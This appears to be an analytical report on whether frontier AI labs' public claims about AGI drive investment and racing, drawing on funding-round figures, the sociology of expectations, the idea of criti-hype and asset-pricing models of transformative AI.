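# How AI labs' public claims about transformative AI affect investment and the race between labs

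## The claims, the money and how one might drive the other

Frontier labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Their leaders say publicly that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, may arrive soon. Many of them also say it could do catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Anthropic need a great deal of outside money because compute (the chips and data-center capacity that train and run the models) costs more than they currently earn from customers. Google DeepMind can draw on its parent, Alphabet, so the need to raise money applies mostly to the other two. Some people suspect that bold claims attract investment, which speeds up development, and that faster development then gives the labs grounds for more bold claims.

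The labs more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They note that some leaders of frontier labs expect it within one to four years. In the latest large expert survey they cite, the median forecast is 2047, for a somewhat stricter standard. Some of the shortest forecasts therefore come from people who raise money on the prospect of AGI, though this does not prove the forecasts wrong.

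### Three kinds of statement

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do now or will do later. When OpenAI (2026) announced its March funding, it described GPT-5.4 as "our most capable model yet". OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) made a forecast, promising that SoftBank's support would help "pave the way toward AGI".

A danger warning is a claim that AI could cause serious harm, without a call to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a mild one on the day his company's shares began trading. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported him saying there was "a gigantic difference" between how AI will go with little attention to safety and how it will go with an obsession with it.

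A slowdown call is a request that labs or governments limit the pace of AI development. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows.

Investors have reason to react differently to capability claims, danger warnings and calls to slow down. A capability claim, if true, is good news about the product. A danger warning implies that the product is powerful, but also that it could bring lawsuits and regulation. A call to slow down, if everyone heeds it, delays future income. Real statements mix these categories, and talk about safety can itself be a selling point. In its September 2025 funding announcement, Anthropic (2025) listed "our focus on safety" among the reasons for its commercial growth.

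### How a frontier lab raises money

A private lab sells new shares in rounds to investors it has chosen. The price per share, multiplied by the number of shares that exist after the sale, gives the post-money valuation, which is a price for the whole company including the new cash. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, recounts that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to invest in OpenAI's March 2026 round at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Adding the round's $122 billion gives the headline figure of $852 billion. Investors committed money for about 14% of the company, and the other 86% is valued at the same price per share. Peterson cautions that this can overstate what the whole company is worth, because the shares sold in such rounds may carry protections that other shares lack.

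Revenue figures need similar care. Labs usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's $2 billion a month, for example, becomes $24 billion. In a fast-growing company, the run rate is far higher than actual sales over the past year. Anthropic's run rate was $10 billion at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but Peterson puts its revenue for that year at nearly $4.6 billion. Run rates are unaudited, and labs seem to differ on whether they count sales through cloud partners before or after the partner's cut. The figures can also change sharply. In September 2026, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), which cites *Financial Times* reporting.

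Labs secure compute through contracts that run for years. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, roughly eleven times its run rate in May 2026. About 80% of that sum is either non-cancellable or owed however little capacity Anthropic uses. Some suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia anchored OpenAI's March 2026 funding round along with SoftBank, and three memory chip makers (Micron, Samsung and SK hynix) invested in Anthropic's May round. A supplier may get some of its investment back as orders, so the investment is weak evidence of what it believes about transformative AI.

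A public offering lets ordinary investors buy shares in a lab. The lab first files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the US securities regulator, as Anthropic did confidentially in June 2026, before it had set a price or a number of shares. After the regulator's review, the lab publishes a prospectus, prices the shares and sells them. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Early reports put the proceeds at $81 billion. The total when the sale closed was $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), because the banks running the offering used an option to buy more shares. Chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

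The table lists the main financings. Its figures up to May 2026 match the labs' own announcements, including Anthropic's in February and May. The amount and valuation of OpenAI's November round come from people who spoke to Reuters (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026), and the sales figure beside them is from Landymore. The last column divides the valuation by annualized sales to give a rough revenue multiple.

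| Date | Financing | Money | Valuation | Reported sales pace | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | none given | – |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | above $5 billion a year | below 37 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion a year | 27 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion, committed | $852 billion | about $2 billion a month | 35.5 |
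| May 2026 | Anthropic, Series H | $65 billion, of which hyperscalers had already committed $15 billion | $965 billion | above $47 billion a year | below 21 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, first part of a round | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion a year (September) | 25 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, public offering and private sale | $119.5 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders | $1.5 trillion | none in the closing notice | – |

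(Hyperscalers are the owners of very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.)

### The feedback loop

Written out, the suspicion is a chain:

claims → beliefs → valuations → capital → capability → new claims

Each arrow is a causal statement of its own, and the loop closes only if all of them hold.

If labs' claims change what investors believe, investors' forecasts should move after a statement that carries no news about products or sales. The claim adds nothing if investors discount a chief executive's forecast because he profits from it, or if they had already reached the same view by using the labs' models. Sarma and colleagues think forecasts do influence investors, writing that influential models of AI progress "increasingly shape expectations and investment". They also list the tendency of forecasts to shape what they predict among the limits of current methods.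 But their concern covers all forecasters, and an investor may well trust an outside modeler more than a lab with shares to sell.

Beliefs about transformative AI would affect a lab's valuation mainly through the cash flows investors expect in the distant future. Peterson worked backwards from OpenAI's March valuation and Anthropic's May valuation to the cash flows that would justify them. With a 15% discount rate (the yearly return an investor demands) and a mature cash margin of 25%, OpenAI would need annual revenue of about $1.32 trillion in ten years and Anthropic about $1.47 trillion. With a 10% rate and a 40% margin, they would need $347 billion and $386 billion. In the more demanding case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash flows after year ten, which no sales report can yet show, so beliefs about transformative AI could move the price considerably. This doesn't establish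 that they do, and Peterson says that public documents cannot establish what investors expected. If a valuation rose when AGI forecasts shortened, with revenue and interest rates unchanged, that would support the link. Evidence against it would be valuations that followed sales alone and didn't respond to such changes in forecasts.

The link between valuation and capital is almost arithmetic. A lab that sells a fraction *s* of itself at a post-money valuation *V* raises *s* × *V*. Anthropic sold about 7.1% in September 2025 and raised $13 billion; in May 2026 it sold slightly less, about 6.7%, and raised five times as much, $65 billion. The formula assumes that investors will accept the asking price, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI found that it could not count on this. It had sought up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters, and closed the first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion.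 *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cites a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion by November 12. Landymore writes that in early December the company was still struggling to reach a reduced target of $20 billion, with investors unhappy about its opaque finances and how fast it was burning cash.

Some of the money labs raise goes toward what they need to build more capable models. TheWrap's *OpenAI Valued at $300 Billion After Record-Setting Funding Round* reported that $18 billion of the $40 billion round from March 2025 was for OpenAI's share of Stargate, a data-center program with Oracle and SoftBank. But investment advances capability only if a lab produces better models sooner than it would have without the money. The case for that link would be weaker if the money merely covered the cost of serving customers, or sat idle while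 the lab waited for chips and electricity. According to Landymore, OpenAI's operating loss in a single recent quarter was $13.5 billion, more than the first part of its November round. This figure is ambiguous, because a lab's losses can include what it spends on training.

The link from capability to new claims is the easiest to observe, because the labs often announce both together. In its February 2026 funding notice, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Opus 4.6, could run agents that "manage entire categories of real-world work". Fortune's report on the May round also covered the release of Claude Opus 4.8 and a promise to release a model called Mythos widely within weeks. The loop is complete if claims grow bolder after measured gains and more modest without them. If claims grow bolder regardless of how the models perform, they are attracting money without technical progress to support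 them, which is better described as a bubble.

### The rival explanation

Claims and investment could rise together even if the claims had no effect on investment. As models improve, customers could pay for them, investors could respond to the sales, and executives could describe what is happening. Revenue and measured progress would then cause both the claims and the investment.

OpenAI gave its own account in March 2026, which it called a flywheel. More compute produces more intelligent models, which make better products, and better products bring faster adoption, more revenue and more cash to reinvest. The account doesn't mention public statements. Sarma and colleagues similarly call capital investment "informed bets by actors with skin in the game" and treat it as a real signal of where AI is heading. This conflicts with the view that labs' claims help drive investment, and the difference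 matters for forecasting. If investment partly reflects what labs have said, a forecaster who treats the labs' statements and the investment as separate evidence counts some of the same evidence twice.

Anthropic's funding rounds seem at first glance to favor the rival account. Between September 2025 and May 2026, its valuation grew a little over fivefold while its revenue run rate grew about ninefold, so investors paid a lower multiple of revenue. At September's multiple, the May valuation would have been about $1.7 trillion instead of $965 billion. OpenAI's multiple also fell between March and November. If excitement about transformative AI had been the main driver of valuations, multiples should have risen. This doesn't rule out the loop, because growth normally slows as a company gets larger, and multiples might have fallen further without the claims. Some of the revenue also exists only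 because earlier investors paid for the computers needed to generate it.

The flywheel also does not yet pay for itself. Anthropic's operating losses in 2025 exceeded $8 billion, well above its revenue, and Peterson cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Because this year's sales don't cover next year's data centers, labs need investors, who have to guess about the 2030s. A lab's statements could influence that guess.

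Claims, valuations and compute would all rise under either account, so a chart of the three rising together isn't evidence for one over the other. Better evidence would come from a statement made without a product or sales figures alongside it, or from labs with similar revenue and progress whose leaders talk differently. If the rival account is right, claims should make no difference in either case.

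### Intention, capital and rivals

People arguing about "hype" tend to treat three separate questions as one: what speakers intend, how their claims affect the supply of capital, and how those claims affect the speed of other labs.

Evidence of intention, meaning what people privately believe and want, comes from letters, founding documents and choices that involved sacrifice. Share prices are very weak evidence of it. Whether Amodei meant his remark on listing day is a separate question from whether it helped his company. Anthropic had set its offering price the evening before, so the remark cannot have raised it. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the shares closed that day 17% higher, at $97.17, but Anthropic had sold its new shares in the offering at $83 each. The rise therefore increased the lab's valuation but not the capital it raised in the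 offering.

The effect on rivals needs separate evidence, such as earlier release dates, larger spending plans or shorter safety tests. A race here means competition in which each lab's speed depends on how close it believes its rivals are. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) described investors as pouring billions into "an AI race", but this is a reporter's description of the investment and doesn't show whether any lab sped up because of it. Rivals can also react to a claim without seeing any investment follow. An engineer who hears that a competitor is two years from AGI may work faster. A sincere call for a slowdown could have the same effect if other labs took it as a sign that the speaker was close, even if it lowered the speaker's own valuation.

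## Sociological theory: how promises attract resources

Since the early 1990s, sociologists have studied how claims about technologies shape beliefs and attract money, mostly in fields other than AI. This work, called the sociology of expectations, examines how a promise leads people to hire, lend and build long before anyone can check it. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most when a technology needs steady investment but has yet to prove its use. Frontier labs fit that description only partly, because they already have paying customers, although their investors are also paying for cash flows expected in the 2030s.

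### From promise to requirement

The field's best-known idea, that promises turn into requirements, comes from *Promising technology* (1993), the doctoral thesis of the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente. He developed the idea with Arie Rip and returned to it in *Forceful Futures* (2000). When someone describes what a technology could do and enough other people accept the description, they include it in their plans and begin to treat the promised performance as a target. Engineers have to meet it, managers have to budget for it, and anyone who ignores it has to explain why. The target also protects the work from demands for quick results, and whatever the work produces then supports the next promise. In a research project at the chemical company AKZO, van Lente found that expectations both shaped the research agenda and shielded the project.

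Another of his cases, the worldwide race for high-definition television, includes all of these steps. The promise came from engineers at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, who had worked since the 1960s toward a picture with 1,125 lines, about twice as many as existing sets showed. In 1986 Japan, with American support, asked the international body for broadcasting standards to adopt NHK's system for studios everywhere. European governments and electronics firms blocked the proposal. They accepted the promise of high-definition television but objected to buying it from Japan, so Europe now needed its own system.

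That same year, Philips, Thomson and other firms began a joint project, partly publicly funded, to build one called HD-MAC. Their engineers had specifications to meet and were protected from market pressure for several years. In 1990, the American company General Instrument proposed an all-digital system, which made the mostly analog European design look obsolete. Europe abandoned HD-MAC in 1993, and American regulators adopted a digital standard in 1996.

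Television pictures did get sharper, as promised, but Europe spent years on a system that lost. It's less clear how much of the spending the promise caused, because European governments already wanted to protect their electronics industry from Japanese competition and might have subsidized some other product without it. The case is relevant to AI mainly because the pressure on rivals didn't depend on share prices. If governments and investors accept AGI as the goal of AI research, a lab with no plan for AGI faces roughly the same pressure as a European television maker did in 1986.

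### Moving before the others have moved

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, van Lente and colleagues, 2006) treats expectations as a way for funders and researchers to coordinate. It would be foolish for researchers to enter a field without grants, or for funders to support one without researchers, but a shared expectation lets either group move first. Van Lente's thesis gives the example of membranes, thin filters that separate substances, where a community formed around the promise of a possible future technology.

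Chip factories and data centers take years to build, so their owners must commit money before they know which models will need the capacity. A bold public forecast could raise investment even if everyone discounts it, because each company mainly needs to know what the others are planning for.

The economic sociologist Jens Beckert, in *Imagined futures* (2013), asks how people make decisions in such conditions. He starts from an old distinction between risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. An investor in a lab that may or may not build AGI faces uncertainty because, unlike a roulette player, they have no reliable probabilities to put into a calculation. Beckert argues that people in this position act on "fictional expectations", images of the future that they treat as if they were true. These images have to be convincing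 but don't have to be true, which leaves room for powerful actors to shape them. Beckert (2021) attributes much of organizations' power to their ability to construct credible images of this kind.

Beckert's term "fictional" does not imply fraud. He also distinguishes investors from readers of novels, who have no reason to demand proof. Investors compare a story with the facts they have, and their belief can collapse when the facts contradict it.

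*Fictional expectations and the crisis of contemporary capitalism* (Beckert, 2016) gives examples from financial markets, including the July 2012 promise by Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Interest rates on Greek and Portuguese government debt fell significantly right afterward, although Beckert points out that the speech had changed nothing about either economy. It would be a mistake to apply this example directly to AI labs.

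Draghi ran the European Central Bank, which can create euros and buy bonds with them, so he was telling investors what the bank was going to do. A lab's chief executive has no comparable power to bring about AGI.

The 1999 book *Dow 36,000* may be the closer match. It predicted that the Dow Jones index of American shares, then at about 10,600, would reach 36,000 within six years. In 2005 the index was still below 11,000. Beckert's remaining example is a story that frightened investors. In 1997 they took a downturn in Thailand as a sign of trouble across Asia and pulled their money out of countries such as South Korea, which created the difficulties they had feared.

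### Theories that change what they describe

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a stricter version of the same thing in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). His main case is the Black–Scholes formula, which gives a price for options (contracts that let the holder buy or sell a share later at a fixed price). Economists published the formula in 1973, the year an options exchange opened in Chicago, and at first the exchange's prices often differed from it. Traders then began to carry sheets of prices calculated from the formula, and they bought options priced below it and sold those priced above it. Over the rest of the decade, actual prices moved closer to the formula, though cheaper trading probably helped too. MacKenzie's strong sense of "performativity" refers to cases like this, where people make a theory truer by using it. He also allowed for the reverse, where use makes a theory less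 true. After the crash of October 1987, option prices moved away from the formula and stayed away.

Traders could make Black–Scholes true because it was a theory about prices, and traders set prices. Investors can likewise make a lab's valuation true, at least for a while, by paying it. Their money can fund more attempts at AGI, but it can't make AGI possible. So a claim about what a lab is worth can be performative in MacKenzie's strong sense, while the truth of a claim about when AGI will arrive also depends on the technology. A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts, if developers heed it, and may later look like a false alarm.

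### Ordinary hype and deep hype

The most popular model of hype is the "hype cycle", which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, drew in 1995. In it, a breakthrough attracts publicity, expectations peak, disappointment follows, and the technology then slowly finds its real uses. But *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps only a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into disappointment never recover. The cycle therefore gives investors little reason to expect AI shares to recover after a slump. It also doesn't explain why some promises attract money and others don't, which is the central question of *The business of expectations*, a study of organizations whose business is making such promises.

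Ordinary hype grows up around a particular breakthrough or product and fades fairly soon. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI doesn't follow this short cycle. "Deep hype" is long-term overpromising about a transformation of civilization. Its uncertainties are so many and extend so far ahead that hardly anyone can check the promises now. Investment can therefore continue, because there is no obvious date by which the promises will have failed. Belsunces Gonçalves draws on public statements and documents by AGI's leading figures to sort the uncertainties into nine kinds, four about the technology itself and five about its effects.

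| Concerns | Uncertainty | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Conceptual | What "general" means |
| | Application | Which tasks AGI would do |
| | Temporal | When it will arrive |
| | Value | How it would make a profit |
| Its effects | Governance | Who should control it, and how strictly |
| | Economic | What happens to jobs, prices and inequality |
| | Geopolitical | Whether it would let one country dominate others |
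| | Existential | Whether it would rescue humanity or destroy it |
| | Ethical | Whether building it is a duty |

The vagueness of general intelligence helps its promoters, because if a prediction fails they can move on to another use or another date. A failure is hard to recover from when the promise is narrow, as it is for a technology such as insulin.

In Belsunces Gonçalves's account, the money comes from venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. These investors speculate in four ways: they imagine markets that don't exist yet, finance companies that have no profits, bet on technologies that nobody has built, and back projects presented as protecting humanity's future, including AI safety. Because bold stories attract funding, they encourage founders to overpromise, and the funding then makes the stories more believable. The last kind of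 speculation would make a lab's warnings about catastrophe a reason for some investors to fund it.

The argument has a weak premise. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether it is feasible. If it is, many of the same statements are forecasts of varying quality. The paper also gets the order of two events wrong, which matters because the argument is about which statements set off which reactions. It places the open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models after Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 16, 2023, but the Future of Life Institute had published the letter on March 22.

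Other parts of the account are testable, though Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't test them. One is the claim that changes in AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles, which someone could check by comparing the dates of forecasts and funding rounds. Another is the description of AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon, but one of the paper's own examples doesn't recede: Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he gave the same date in 2023. Dario Amodei's 2024 forecast that AGI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer fits the theory better, because hardly any outcome would prove it wrong.

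Events since 2025 have also weakened part of the case. As the labs' sales have grown, it has become less uncertain whether their technology can earn money. Venture capital explains the labs' early years better than their recent funding rounds, in which suppliers were among the main investors.

### Criti-hype

Beckert's Asian example suggests that frightening stories drive money away, but Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, described in a 2021 essay how they might attract it. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology but presents the effects as bad instead of good. He thought some social media critics, for example, were advertising the companies' products by accepting the companies' own account of how well they could steer people's behavior.

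Vinsel was writing mainly about outside critics. Applied to the labs' own warnings about danger, the idea becomes a hypothesis with two steps. First, a warning that a model could help someone design a weapon implies that the model is good at science. Second, investors give more weight to that ability than to the harm, perhaps because they expect other people to bear the harm. If they expect the lab to bear it, the second step fails and the warning costs the lab money.

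Belsunces Gonçalves makes a related argument about "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's term for imagined threats that distract from current problems. On this view, talk of extinction lets technology leaders present themselves as the ethical guardians of AI. That would give them a political advantage even if it had no effect on valuations.

Researchers could test criti-hype by comparing how investors react to warnings that make a model look capable and warnings that make it look flawed. For example, a lab might announce that its model can break into banks' computers, or that its model leaks customers' data. Both announcements are alarming, but only the first also advertises the model's abilities. If criti-hype is right and the possible damage is about the same, the first should raise the lab's valuation, or at least lower it less than the second. If investors treat the two alike,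 they are probably responding to the harm.

A result supporting criti-hype would not mean that the warnings are false. Under Vinsel's definition, the claim must be inflated, and finding out whether it is requires examining the model. Whether the labs' leaders believe their warnings is a separate question.

### What would count against the theory

The sociology of expectations rests largely on case studies, and researchers tend to pick cases with spectacular hype, as the literature on railway and internet booms suggests. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what eventually happens. That may well be true, but the choice of cases could make the mismatch seem more common than it is.

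Case studies are better at showing how a promise influences people, as in the European reaction to NHK, than at showing how much difference it makes. Suppose 100 new technologies have bold promoters, another 100 have modest ones, and ten in each group win large investments, so boldness makes no difference. A researcher who studies only the ten bold successes will still find that a grand promise preceded each investment. To measure the effect of boldness, the researcher also needs to study the 90 bold technologies that did not win large investments and the ten modest ones that did.

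It would count against the theory if, among technologies with similar demonstrated performance, those with bolder promoters raised no more money than the rest, or if promises usually came after the money, as companies justified spending they had already planned. To be testable, the theory must also define in advance what makes a promise credible. Otherwise, its supporters could treat investment after a promise as evidence of the power of expectations, and dismiss a lack of investment by saying the promise wasn't credible enough.

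A promise that causes investment may still be correct. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of working without large investment and a 40% chance with it. Investors who all think the chance is 5% will stay away, which keeps it at 5%. If a promoter convinces them all that the chance is 40%, they invest and it becomes 40%, so the forecast is accurate. But if the chance is 5% however much anyone spends, the same speech could attract the same money with a false forecast. Proof that labs' claims attract capital would therefore leave open whether the claims are exaggerated.

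## Financial theory: how a chance of transformative AI enters a share price

A share is a claim on cash that a company may pay out later, and its price is what investors will pay for that claim today. Financial economists have several models of how the prospect of transformative AI would change that price, and the models differ on whether it would rise or fall. In some, a frightening forecast makes an AI company more valuable, and in others a hopeful forecast lowers share prices.

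### Working backwards from the price

Peterson's estimates of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify their valuations come from one equation:

λ*P* = Σ *R*ₜ*m*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ + *q* × *R*₁₀*m*₁₀(1 + *g*) / [(*r* − *g*)(1 + *r*)¹⁰]

*P* is the post-money valuation, and λ is the share of it that belongs to the operating business (all of it, in the main case). The sum runs over the next ten years. *R*ₜ is revenue in year *t*, which grows from its current level by the same percentage each year. The margin *m*ₜ is the share of revenue left as cash after costs, taxes and investment, and it rises in equal steps from −10% to a mature level. Dividing by (1 + *r*)ᵗ discounts cash at the rate *r* for each year until it arrives. The last term covers cash flow after year ten, assuming it grows at *g*, or 2% a year, forever. Setting *q* below 1 reduces that term for a more skeptical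 estimate. The unknown is *R*₁₀, the revenue needed in year ten.

| Discount rate and mature margin | OpenAI, valued at $852 billion | Anthropic, valued at $965 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 15% and 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% and 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% and 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| 15% and 25%, counting cash after year ten at half | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |

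Under the stricter assumptions (15% and 25%), OpenAI's sales would have to grow 49% a year for ten years and Anthropic's 41%. Under the more lenient ones (10% and 40%), OpenAI's would have to grow 31% a year and Anthropic's 23%. If the world spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, a figure Peterson uses for scale, the two companies would need to collect 56% of it under the stricter assumptions and 15% under the more lenient ones. Valuations have since risen. Interpolating between Peterson's cases shows that Anthropic's listing price of $1.5 trillion would require roughly $2.3 trillion of revenue under the stricter assumptions.

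Today's sales have little direct effect on the share price because most of the value lies beyond year ten. Peterson finds that doubling the starting revenue lowers the required year-ten figure by only 2–3%. Persuading investors to expect about 3% more revenue in year ten would therefore raise the price as much as doubling current sales with no change to the ten-year forecast. In practice, investors would also raise their forecast if sales doubled in a year, because that is some of the best evidence they have about year ten. The calculation is thus also consistent with the view that revenue drives valuations.

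The discount rate matters at least as much. For each dollar of cash flow in year ten, all later cash flows are worth $1.94 today at a discount rate of 15%, and $4.92 at 10%. An investor who becomes more confident in a lab's future, and so accepts a lower return, will pay far more for its shares even without expecting any extra cash.

### A danger warning in numbers

Peterson's formula follows a single path of revenue, whereas a belief in transformative AI is usually a belief in some chance of an enormous outcome. A simpler formula shows how such a chance enters the price:

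price = (1 − *h*)[*pT* + (1 − *p*)*N*]

Here *p* is the chance that the lab builds transformative AI, *T* is what the company is worth today if it does, and *N* is what it is worth if it doesn't. The chance of losing everything is *h*. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Prices are in trillions of dollars, and *N* is fixed at 0.5.

| Case | *p* | *h* | *T* | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
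| Before the warning | 5% | 0 | 10 | 0.975 |
| Investors believe the warning | 8% | 2% | 10 | 1.235 |
| The warning also brings regulation that cuts *T* by 40% | 8% | 2% | 6 | 0.921 |
| Investors learn only about the harm | 5% | 2% | 10 | 0.956 |
| No warning, but a slowdown delays *T* by two years | 5% | 0 | 7.56 | 0.853 |

The warning raises the price by about 27% because investors infer from it that the technology is more powerful than they thought. Each extra percentage point of *p* adds nearly 0.1 to the price, while each point of *h* subtracts only about 0.01. This is the criti-hype effect, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the warning raises *p*. If investors already knew how capable the model was, they would learn only about the harm, and the price would fall slightly. Regulation can also reverse the result if it cuts *T* by more than about a third, leaving the lab worse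 off than if it had said nothing. The slowdown case uses a 15% discount rate, at which a two-year delay reduces *T* by 24%.

The formula makes danger warnings look better for the share price than they are, because it spreads the chance of ruin evenly over all futures, including those in which AI turns out to be ordinary software. The catastrophes that labs warn about would mostly happen in the futures where AI is transformative, which are also the ones where the shares pay best. If all of the 2% falls in those futures, the chance of collecting *T* is 6% instead of 8%, and the price after the warning is 1.06. That is still a gain, but an *h* of less than 3% would be enough to erase it, compared with almost 23% in the original formula.

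### Losing one company and losing everything

Extinction differs from other kinds of ruin because it destroys every other investment too. Suppose a lab's shares are worth *A* if humanity survives and a supermarket's are worth *B*. With a chance *h* of extinction, the prices become (1 − *h*)*A* and (1 − *h*)*B*, and their ratio is *A*/*B* whatever *h* is. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that this holds for any two assets that pay out on the same date. An investor who comes to fear extinction would sensibly save less and spend more now, but has no reason to swap the lab's shares for the supermarket's.

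A risk of extinction lowers the share price of a company whose profits lie far in the future somewhat more than that of one that pays out soon. With a 1% chance of extinction each year, a payment due in five years has a 95% chance of reaching someone who can spend it, and a payment due in twenty years has an 82% chance.

But a disaster that ruins only the lab, such as a huge liability claim, a government seizure or a ban on its main product, would lower *A* and leave *B* unchanged, so the investor would have somewhere better to put the money. A lab's share price may therefore fall less, relative to other shares, if the lab warns that AI could kill everyone than if it warns that its own model could cause an accident it would have to pay for.

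### AI shares as insurance

The discussion so far has assumed that a dollar is worth the same in every future, but it would be worth more to someone who had lost their job. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote the body of the paper from his outline.

The "singularity" of the title is a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the model's main case, it raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Most of the gains go to people with stakes in AI that the public cannot buy, such as founders' shares. Dividends more than triple at publicly traded AI companies but rise by only 20% at other companies. AI shares therefore pay out most when the household is poor, and at the model's level of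 risk aversion, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to it as before. The household will pay extra for these shares, much as people buy fire insurance at a price above the average payout.

Small probabilities have large effects. The table gives the price of a share divided by its annual dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
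|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. If one singularity in five kills everyone, they cost only 1.7 times as much, because the shares can't insure investors against a singularity that kills them. Extinction left relative prices unchanged in the supermarket example, but it lowers the relative price of AI shares here because Chen keeps the total chance of a singularity fixed. Each extinction therefore replaces a future in which AI shares would have paid large dividends.

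Chen's model implies that a warning about mass unemployment could raise AI share prices, because even people who dread it and expect no overall benefit to themselves might buy the shares as insurance. But the model's numbers are chosen, not estimated, and it fits ordinary savers much better than the sovereign funds and chip makers that bought into the labs' private rounds, which have no wages to insure. Ordinary savers could buy Anthropic directly only from November 2026. In the model, wider access to AI ownership and government transfers to displaced workers both shrink the premium, because they reduce the need for insurance. A lab that warned of job losses and successfully campaigned for redistribution would therefore weaken this reason to own its shares.

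Chen's paper also suggests that people may want to halt AI partly because they cannot buy enough of this insurance. In the preface, which he wrote himself, Chen says that the proposition behind this idea is incorrect as stated, though it does hold if there is no extinction risk.

### Uncertainty, and why prices may rise and then fall

Investors can pay more for a technology when its growth is more uncertain, even if they don't fear it or expect faster growth on average, because growth compounds. A company that is certain to grow 10% a year will be 4.2 times its present size in 15 years. If it has equal chances of growing 20% a year and not growing at all, its average growth rate is still 10%, but its average final size is 8.2 times the present one, because the good case compounds to 15.4 times. A lab's statements could therefore raise its share price by widening the range of growth rates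 that investors consider possible, even if their average growth forecast stayed the same.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, use this effect to explain why the shares of innovative companies often rise sharply and then crash. While a technology is small, its failure would barely reduce anyone's overall wealth, so investors can spread the risk while keeping the chance of large gains. As it becomes likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, a disappointment would hit most people's investments at once. Investors therefore demand a higher return, which pushes prices down.

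Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of a technology that starts with roughly a 2% chance of large-scale adoption eight years later. In the histories that ended in adoption, the innovative companies' value relative to their capital first rose on good news about productivity. It then fell, on average over five years, as the higher discount rate outweighed the good news. This rise and fall looks like a bubble, but investors in the model make no mistake, because they could not have known beforehand that their technology would be one of the few to succeed.

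American share prices fit the pattern in two periods. Railroad shares fell more than others in the years up to 1857, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than the older exchanges up to 2002, while becoming about twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market. Investors who had been overexcited and then became more realistic could also have caused much of this. The faster growth in US productivity after 2002 is better evidence for Pástor and Veronesi's theory, since overexcitement alone would not lead us to expect it.

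If they are right, a crash in AI shares would not prove that the labs had misled anyone. But the innovative companies in the model use the new technology without owning it, as Amazon used the internet, so they gain nothing when everyone else adopts it. Frontier labs, by contrast, sell their technology, so wide adoption would bring them revenue that could offset the higher discount rate, and their shares might fall less, or not at all.

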